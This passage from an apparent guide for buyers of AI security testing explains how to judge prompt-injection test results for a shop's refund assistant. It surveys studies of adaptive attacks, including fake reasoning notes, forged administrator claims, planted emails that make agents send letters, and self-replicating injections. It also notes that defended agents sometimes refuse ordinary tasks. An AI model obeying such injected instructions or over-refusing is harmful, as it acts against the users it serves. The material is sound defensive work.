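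The buyer still needs people to decide what the test is for. Somebody has to learn how the shop makes and loses money, and recognize that refunding a stranger would cost it less than leaking its customers' addresses. People who understand the product are also more likely to notice when an agent has spent five hours on something unimportant, and to doubt its report that there is nothing left to try.

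The other main thing to pay for is checking the findings. In the forty-tester study, each AI-assisted tester submitted about twenty candidate findings after eight hours of work. If each takes half an hour to reproduce, checking them takes ten hours, which is longer than the test. The seven candidates from a tester working without AI would take three and a half hours. A firm that cuts its quotation from eight days to two because an agent now does the attacking may also have cut the checking, which the shop's developers would then have to do.

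The buyer should also insist on a named person who is responsible for the scope, signs the report and can explain it to the developers. That person should have reproduced every serious finding, whether a colleague or an agent found it first.

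## What does a report with no serious findings establish?

Suppose the shop's testers finish their eight days and report a few minor faults but nothing serious. The report doesn't establish that the assistant is secure, which is what the shop would like to tell its customers. One improper refund would have proved that a weakness existed, but a failed attack proves only that one attempt failed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes this asymmetry as inherent in computer security, where observation can show that something is insecure but not that it is secure. In a talk on the same subject, Herley said that no test can establish that an arbitrary system is secure.

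Attempts can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train models to resist injection, the researchers ran an automated attacker that improves its injections by comparing their scores. Against most combinations of model and defence, every injection scored zero, so the scores gave the attacker no way to improve. The researchers therefore did not report the result as evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks. In a simpler case, if the shop's login system blocked the test account after ten messages, the tester's script might record another 290 failures for messages that never reached the model. Buyers should ask how many of the attempts reached the part under test.

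A clean report is still evidence. How much it should reassure the shop depends on how likely the testers were to find a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose the shop initially thinks there is a 50% chance of such a flaw. If the testers would find it 80% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, a clean report lowers it only to about 44%. Nobody knows this detection rate for a real test, and a large number of failed attempts can make it look higher than it is.

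### The arithmetic of failed attempts

If each try of an attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet had a particular disaster in the operating theatre and might think they never would.

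By this rule, the success rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 failures. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Failed tries in the test | Highest success rate they allow | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
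| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The first row applies to a developer who fixes a flaw and reruns the attack 40 times. The last row shows how much testing a developer would need to be fairly confident that an attacker with 100 tries would probably fail every time.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the product. If the shop suspended any account that sent ten suspicious receipts, an attack with a 1% success rate would have about a 10% chance of working at least once per account. A per-account limit does less against an indirect injection, since an attacker can send the same email to a hundred people and get a hundred tries.

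The rule also assumes that the tries are independent, which they seldom are. If the testers write ten receipts and submit each one thirty times, they have made 300 tries and know a fair amount about those ten receipts. But they have tested only ten wordings, and even if all ten fail, 26% of similar wordings could plausibly work. The report should therefore give the number of different attacks as well as the number of tries.

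### Attackers choose their attacks

Even if 300 different attacks all fail, the result puts an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks like those 300. Suppose there are a thousand plausible ways to word a fraudulent receipt, and only one of them works, getting a refund half the time. Testers who pick wordings at random will succeed on 0.05% of tries on average, and they have an 86% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row. The 1% upper bound they calculate from those failures will be correct for wordings picked at random. But an attacker who discovers the wording that works, or buys it from somebody who has, will use it every time and succeed on about half of their tries.

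An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much a test's result depends on the attacker. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which a model carries out a task for a user and reads tool output containing an injection. The attack succeeds if the model makes a particular tool call unrelated to the task. Sixteen AI agents, in teams of two, worked on each injection, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they had up to 320 tries per scenario.

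In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models each attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, and none of them broke any scenario within 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 within the full 320.

A tester using only one of the weaker attackers could have reported up to 15,000 failed tries. The 3/n rule would have put the success rate below 0.02% per try and the share of vulnerable scenarios below about 3%. Both limits would have been right for that attacker but much too low for the stronger one. The figures don't apply to Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model. The attackers' goals were also harmless, which probably made the injections harder to recognise. But the comparison between attackers is fair, and it gives buyers a reason to ask which model, if any, the testers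 used.

### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is the best-known demonstration of the same problem. The researchers tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. They released the paper in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

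Some of the defences added instructions to the model's input, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter around it, and the rest relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The automated attacks all repeated the same cycle of proposing attempts, scoring the results, and using the most promising attempts to write new ones. In the version most relevant to hired testers, a language model rewrote injections for up to 800 tries per scenario.

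The table lists some of the model and defence combinations that looked strongest against a standard injection. Each rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached its goal.

| Defence | Model | Standard injection | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
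| Filter (PIGuard) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Second run to detect hijacked tool calls (MELON) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The last column leaves out the scenarios that the search never broke. In the other scenarios, the search usually needed only a few dozen tries, which a hired tester could make in a day. If a product withstands a fixed list of attacks, a tester who searches for new ones may therefore still break it within a day.

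Some of these attackers had information that an outsider would lack. The search against the filters used the filter's confidence score, for instance, and an attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked did better than one who didn't. Nasr and colleagues consider this a fair test because security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design. If hired testers fail even though they can see the defences, that is better evidence that the defences work than if they fail without seeing them.

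Later studies found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several of the same defences on a small model and reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed ones. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of several leading models using fixed disguises such as codes and role play, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that an AI rewrote after a refusal, usually within the first or second rewrite. A handful of adaptive attempts can therefore be a stronger test than 50,000 fixed ones.

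### Five hundred competitors and one hired team

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their injections. In the 29 scenarios where the competitors could be compared with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario.

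A company that hires two testers does not get the combined result of 500 people. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. At least one person broke each scenario, so a buyer who had hired the best competitor would have received a false clean result for a quarter of them.

The comparison is approximate. Competitors chose how much effort to spend on each scenario, the search ran only once, and hired testers may know far more about the product than a competitor did. A good team with the source code might beat 75%. But a hired team has to divide its time between the model, the refund service, the search index and everything else in scope, whereas the competitors only had to write injections.

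### Counting the first try and counting fifteen

Testers who try each attack only once can get a clean result from a system that fails regularly when an attacker keeps trying. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured this difference in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using 21 scenarios they wrote. In one, the defending model must keep a password secret, and in another it must reject a forged change to a reviewer's score. Three leading models of early 2026 took turns as attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to fifteen rounds and could learn from earlier ones, but the defender started afresh each round.

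| Defender | Contests lost in the first round | Contests lost within fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstract there gave a slightly higher range for the later rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended after fifteen rounds, so the results don't show how high it would have gone.

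Part of this increase could have come from repetition alone. GPT-5.4 lost none of its 315 first rounds, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with an attack success rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with fifteen independent tries would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, more than the observed 9.5%. Learning also mattered in a separate test on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those with just as many tries but without that history won none of 36.

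When the defender could remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate instead fell from 57% to 31%. An attacker who can open a new chat after every refusal therefore has an advantage, and testers who stay in one long chat may miss it.

A buyer also cannot calculate the success rate over many attempts from the success rate of one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios evidently resisted much better than others, which testers could learn only by making the hundred attempts.

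### One test, several success rates

Two accurate summaries of the same test can give very different impressions of risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's safety tests, reports that an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the tries succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every try had been equally likely to succeed, it would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. The successes were clustered, so the average success rate understates the danger in the weak scenarios and overstates it in the others.

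The same document reports that when Opus 5 used a web browser with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten tries at each. The Decoder covered this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/n rule, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding within ten tries in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is good for a browser agent, and much better than a buyer could have expected a year earlier, but it doesn't rule out success by an attacker who tries more than ten times.

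The clean result also applies to the product with its safeguards, not to the model alone. Without the safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had the same clean result with the safeguards on, but attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios with them off. A company that built its own agent on Opus 5 would not automatically get those safeguards, so it could not assume the result applied to its agent.

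A clean result in one part of a product may not carry over to another either. According to VentureBeat, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. Similarly, 300 failed attack messages in the shop's chat window are poor evidence that its receipt uploads are secure.

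### Defences that have held up better

Some newer defences have lost much less of their effectiveness when the attacker adapts. Models themselves have also improved. The automated attacker succeeded on 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the strongest attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios, while older Gemini models withstood it in 10 or fewer. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model for web agents that kept detecting nearly all attacks, including ones aimed at the guard itself. The evidence for this guard comes from its developers, as did the near-zero figures for most of the twelve earlier defences, so outsiders should try to break it before anyone relies on it.

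The strongest results involve ordinary code that the model can't override. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences for protecting secrets from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works because its developers know which secrets to look for. A similar filter couldn't block every refund the shop will regret, because nobody could list them all in advance.

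Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. It cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handmade attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They warn that this was one type of attack on a small, weak model, and that a stronger attack remains untested.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a defence tested by experiment with a mathematical proof. The defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The proof covers a boundary that prevents untrusted text from authorising actions, and none of twelve adaptive attempts crossed it. Twelve failed attempts alone would be compatible with a success rate of 22%, but confidence in the boundary comes from the proof, and the attempts were a check for mistakes in it.

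Nasr and colleagues left a related type of defence out of their automated search. These defences make the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so in most of the chosen scenarios an injection could not have changed which tools the agent called. Such defences suit only some tasks.

### What a second team adds

If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw and work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If they share tools and habits, that chance is closer to 30%.

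Jain and colleagues found that different attackers contribute different attacks. Against GPT-5.4, for example, the best single attacking model found 16 distinct successful inputs, and all three together found 30. Across the defenders, the combined total was 1.7 to 2.2 times that of the best attacker. Three attackers also had three times as many contests as a single attacker, so some of the gain may have come from extra tries.

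Two teams also allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The method is called capture-recapture. If the first team reports n1 findings, the second reports n2, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

The second team found m of the first team's n1 findings, so its detection rate was about m/n1. If it detected the same share of all the flaws, dividing its n2 findings by that share gives the total.

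In the study of forty testers, the unassisted group made 62 distinct findings and the assisted group made 104, with 46 in common. The formula puts the total at 62 × 104 / 46, or about 140. Together the groups had found 120, so about 20 remained undiscovered. At least some of these were real, because the AI that Yu and colleagues ran on its own made eight findings that neither group had.

Twenty people worked on each side of that comparison. Two hired teams would produce far fewer findings, so the estimate would be unreliable. If they reported 12 and 10 findings with 6 in common, the formula would give an estimate of 20. That estimate would rise to 30 with 4 in common and fall to 15 with 8.

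The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams' successes are independent. Shared habits usually make the estimate too low. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and each team finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each team reports about 50 findings, and about 41 of these are in common, so the formula gives a total of 61. The teams have found 59 between them, so they will conclude that they are nearly finished when 41 flaws remain. Two firms that use the same checklist or AI model will tend to make this mistake. If the teams have different assignments, their findings can overlap so little that the estimate is too high.

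The formula can't be applied to two clean reports, because there is no overlap to count. The teams could apply it to their minor findings instead, but an estimate of how many cookie settings they missed has little bearing on serious flaws. A better check is for the shop to plant serious flaws in the test copy, as in a paid trial of a firm. If the testers find all five planted flaws, their clean report on everything else deserves more trust, although five out of five is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 55%. The planted flaws also need to be as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to judge.

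### What testing can settle

The asymmetry helps the buyer when somebody makes a confident claim. If a supplier says that its guardrail stops all prompt injection, one successful attack refutes the claim, however the testers found it and however many tries they needed. Testing is also the way to find routes that nobody had thought to ask about, such as an administration page left open to the internet. A design document may not mention the page because its writers didn't know it existed.

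Testing can also show whether a specific repair works. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. In the forged-score scenario, successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none of 45, a drop far too large to attribute to chance. In the secret-password scenario, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after the change. Without testing the scenarios separately, the developers could have seen the overall attack success rate fall from 41% to 26% and assumed that the repair helped everywhere.

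Such a retest needs to replay each attack more than once. When the same researchers replayed successful attacks against the same unrepaired model, the attacks worked only 67% of the time. A single replay would therefore fail about one time in three even if the developer had fixed nothing.

Testers need far fewer tries when the control is ordinary code. A dozen well-chosen requests to the shop's refund service can justify more confidence than a thousand refusals from the model. If the service rejects requests for £51, £80 and £500, the shop can be fairly sure that it would also reject £200, because the code compares the amount with a limit in the same way each time. Testers should still try awkward cases, such as two refunds of £40 on one order.

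Finally, repeated testing and repair can increase the effort an attack takes. At the average rates for the two Claude models, an attacker would need about 14 coding attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and about 180 against Opus 5. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt on the shop requires a new account and a new receipt, making 180 attempts isn't worth it for a £50 refund, but it could be for someone who wants to steal a whole customer database.

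A clean report should keep to what the testers did. For the shop, a fair sentence would be: "In eight days of testing on the March release, with guardrails on, two testers submitted 60 different receipts five times each, revising them in response to the assistant's replies, and obtained no improper refund." The testers' logs can support every part of that sentence, and a reader can see that it applies to the March release and to receipts. No number of failed attempts would support a marketing claim such as "Independent experts have confirmed that our assistant is secure against prompt injection."

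## What does continuous testing add?

Continuous testing repeats attacks, mostly by machine, and is meant to keep the results current. The shop's clean report covers the March release. Suppose the provider retires that release in April. In May the shop rewrites the system prompt, lets the assistant change delivery addresses and adds suppliers' manuals to the search index. In June a researcher publishes a new way to disguise instructions in a receipt. By July the report describes a product that no customer uses, tested by people who didn't know about the new technique.

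### How a result goes out of date

These changes call for different responses. A new model or system prompt can change how the assistant reacts to attacks testers have already tried, so rerunning those attacks will show the difference. A new tool changes what a successful attack can do. For example, an injection that once produced only a silly reply could now redirect a parcel. A new document source gives attackers another way in. A newly published attack changes nothing in the product, so the existing tests will keep passing until somebody adds the new attack to them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security-relevant event, especially if the product has tools or private data, and checking each update of the search index for poisoned documents and permission errors.

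A model update can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. An early version of OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found an injection that imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, so the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a product moved from the first model to the second, an old report would greatly overstate the risk from these attacks.

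Updates can also make a model less resistant to attack, though the published examples concern jailbreaks, and a measured case for prompt injection is hard to find. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness had improved for some categories of harm and declined for others, and counted the result for persuasion attacks as a genuine regression. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replayed jailbreaks across four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that safety did not improve with every generation.

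Old attacks often keep working, too. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated jailbreaking tool, reports that attacks on Grok-2 often succeeded against Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with very little adaptation, although it does not measure how often. So the shop should keep an attack in its test set after repairing the flaw, and after changing models.

### Building the programme

The first step is to turn each finding into a repeatable, automated test. A well-written finding already contains the input and the starting state, but the test also needs a way to detect success. OWASP advises pairing each attack with its own check. If the attack asks for somebody's phone number, the check can look for any series of digits in the reply. If a support ticket contains hidden text asking for a database password, the check can look for a tool call that fetches the password, followed by one that sends data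 out. OWASP considers it generally more effective to detect such effects where they happen than to scan the model's reply.

The set needs harmless cases as well, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests. The shop should include requests from honest customers with broken kettles and check that they still get their refunds.

The second step is to run the set after every change, and also on a schedule, because the provider may change something without the shop's knowledge. Each attack should be tried many times, since it may work only occasionally. The receipt in the sample finding worked in 6 of 40 tries, or 15%. At that rate, a test that submitted the receipt five times would miss the flaw 44% of the time, and one that submitted it twenty times would miss it 4% of the time. Sixty attacks with twenty tries each come to 1,200 conversations, which is reasonable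 overnight but slow for a developer who has changed one sentence of the system prompt. The shop could run a few of the most serious attacks after each edit and the full set every night.

Next, software varies the attacks, because a repair may block only the original wording. The simplest tools swap synonyms, encode the text or change its formatting. OWASP warns against reading too much into a good result. If an attack works but most of its variations fail, the shop is safe mainly from people playing around, because a serious attacker will make the effort to find a variation that works. An attacking model that adapts to each refusal is a harder test.

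Code can check whether an attack moved money, but deciding whether a reply gave bad advice may take another model or a person. If an automated judge wrongly reported a successful attack in 1% of conversations, then 1,200 conversations a night would produce about twelve false alarms every morning, and developers might stop reading them within a few weeks. When OpenAI replayed a collection of human-written injections against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the grader was wrong. People should therefore review the doubtful cases, and also a random sample of the passes, because attacks that the judge missed would otherwise go unnoticed.

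The last step is to watch live use. If a real customer sends a receipt with hidden text, the shop learns what attackers are trying and can add the receipt to the set. The shop should also revisit attacks it left out because it had accepted the risk. OWASP suggests saving these for when the context changes.

### The tools

A company can build most of this from free software. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), last updated on 9 November, compares sixteen tools. Promptfoo suits developers who want tests to run automatically whenever the code changes. NVIDIA's Garak scans a model with a broad range of known jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract data. Microsoft's PyRIT is a Python framework for scripting attacks that unfold over several messages, so it takes more skill to use.

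Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to the same comparison, so a shop that rents an OpenAI model would be testing it with the supplier's tool. This is a small worry, because anyone can read the open-source code and add attacks, but it is a reason to run a second tool occasionally. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. If each try counts as one probe, the shop could run its full set of 1,200 eight times a month, so nightly runs would require a paid edition or another tool. The shop would also pay its model provider for every conversation.

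Commercial platforms handle more of the work. Of the six compared, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which range from a free plan to $1,499 a month, or about $18,000 a year.

Testing tools can create weaknesses. The developers of A.I.G, a free tool from the Chinese company Tencent, say its web platform has no authentication, so a company that put it on the open internet would give strangers access to the attack tools and perhaps to a list of the company's own unrepaired flaws. The shop's permission from its model provider also has to cover nightly runs.

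### Automated attackers at the AI laboratories

AI laboratories have also trained models to attack their own agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one built for the company's browser agent. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Before choosing an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one attack, it planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter.

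OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it, then sent the update to all Atlas users. The company says the automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

In July 2026 the company described a stronger attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained it alongside a group of defending models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. On scenarios recreated from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human competitors.

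That comparison doesn't show that people are no longer needed. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did much better once it could practise on the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead probably comes from practice. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, and in this comparison somebody had already written the scenarios and chosen the goals.

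The closest case to the shop's assistant is a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The price attack used made-up details to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. A penetration tester would recognise the agent's mistake of accepting a claim of authority without checking it.

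OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the trained model's failure rate varies widely with the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and GPT-5.6 failed on less than 4% of indirect injections in the competition scenarios. But Wallace and colleagues had kept some of the strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the training. The model failed on between 11% and just under half of these held-out attacks, depending on the set. A typical attacker would succeed less often, since they chose some of these attacks for their strength, but the 0.05% figure alone would still badly mislead a buyer.

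New kinds of attack also keep appearing. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, where other agents may read them. OpenAI saw this only in simulations. A test limited to single conversations would not detect the spread.

Google DeepMind attacks its own models in a similar way, as in its experiment with teams of agents on Gemini 4 Argon. The shop benefits from this work when it switches to a more resistant model, but it can't use these attackers itself. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. Neither company's experiments covered the shop's refund service.

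### When the larger collection gave the weaker defence

A model trained to attack tends to repeat whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already noted that automated attackers often reused known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In early experiments for GPT-Red, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped.

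*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured the possible drawbacks of this repetition. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small model called Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked far better, breaking 68.75% of the tasks and collecting 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

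The researchers then used each collection to train a copy of the model to resist injection. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack not seen in training. One used fixed text, and the other two rewrote their injections over up to about 250 tries per task. The researchers took the worst of the three results. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

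They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates its own correct behaviour on clean tasks. They also added their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
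| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Each figure is the share of the 40 tasks that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models, but it gave a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons between them.

He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can reuse it on task after task. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but those features responded to differences in wording. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), who introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, reported that it could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands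 of such attacks may learn to resist one trick well but remain vulnerable to others.

To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the attacks by technique. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method then reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model graded how completely those techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after early training. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.6.

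PIPETTE-Red uses the same grade to decide what to reward. An attack earns the extra reward only if it works. The extra reward is 1 minus the grade, so a successful attack that the known techniques fully explain earns nothing extra. The software rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 training steps, which stops the attacker from finding one new trick and repeating it.

The remedy also changes how the agent learns to defend itself. An agent can avoid being hijacked by giving up whenever a document looks suspicious, and standard training can encourage this. After training by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed only 15.46% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21%, so some of the low hijack rates in the table may belong to agents that had stopped being useful. PIPETTE instead trains the agent to check whether what it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action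 serves the user's request. It also rewards individual words and actions instead of only the final outcome. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86% before any training. With the full method, the attackers that rewrote their injections hijacked 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way.

The study used only 40 tasks, so the 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 tasks. If the two defences were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The other three gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are much higher than they would be on typical tasks. The models tested were small, as was the model that wrote the attacks. Nobody checked the grader's judgements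 of technique against human judgements. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause of the difference.

The number of attacks found was a poor guide to the strength of the defence, but the study does not show that collecting more attacks is harmful. PIPETTE-Red found the most working attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every comparison. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, concludes that a buyer who hears of thousands of successful attacks should ask how many were really the same one. The shop should ask this about its own programme, even though it only tests its rented model and does not train it. A useful report would list the techniques tried and the results for each. *AutoPI* (2026) already treats variety of technique as a goal to report alongside the success rate.

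Running the same set every day doesn't solve the problem. If the shop submits the same 60 receipts five times a day for a year and all 109,500 tries fail, about 5% of similar wordings could still plausibly work, the same as after the first day. The year of testing is still worthwhile because it would probably have caught an update that made one of those receipts work, but it would not have found any other receipt that works.

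### Bounties and open competitions

Outsiders can supply attacks that neither the shop nor its software would produce. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public platform called the Arena, where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company redesigned the Arena for agents in October and opened its largest competition so far. The contest offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios came out each week until 2 November.

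The Arena's community chat group has about 15,000 members. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at misleading models. A company hiring a penetration tester would probably never have interviewed this person. A crowd can also spend far more hours on a problem than one team, and some members will pursue an odd idea for a week because they don't have to justify the time to a client.

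The crowd may become less varied. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company has had to work to keep the community from shrinking. Its new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and the company invites the best performers to work on real tests. Participants may use AI agents, but a person must direct each one, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

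Competitors in the public Arena attack models in simulated environments, so they won't discover that the shop's order service returns other customers' records. The shop could reach the same kind of people by offering a bug bounty on its own assistant. It would need to give them test accounts so they don't practise on real customers' orders, and have somebody read the reports promptly so that none are lost, as one sent to Eurostar was.

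The shop would also have to decide what counts as a new flaw. If it paid £500 for every receipt that produced an improper refund, one person could submit twenty rewordings of the same trick and ask for £10,000. If it paid only for the first, nobody would have a reason to report that a reworded version still worked after the repair. A sensible rule would be to pay once for each technique and again for each successful attack on a repaired version.

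### Compared with a hired test

| | Automated tests | Competition or bounty | Hired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each run, plus staff time to maintain the set and check results | Prizes or payments, plus time to read reports | High for each test |
| Novelty | Mostly known attacks and variations, though a trained attacker can find new ones | Often high, but people attack what interests them | Depends on the testers, who can study how the business works |
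| Repeatability | High, with the same inputs after every change | Low | Low, unless the testers hand over their inputs |
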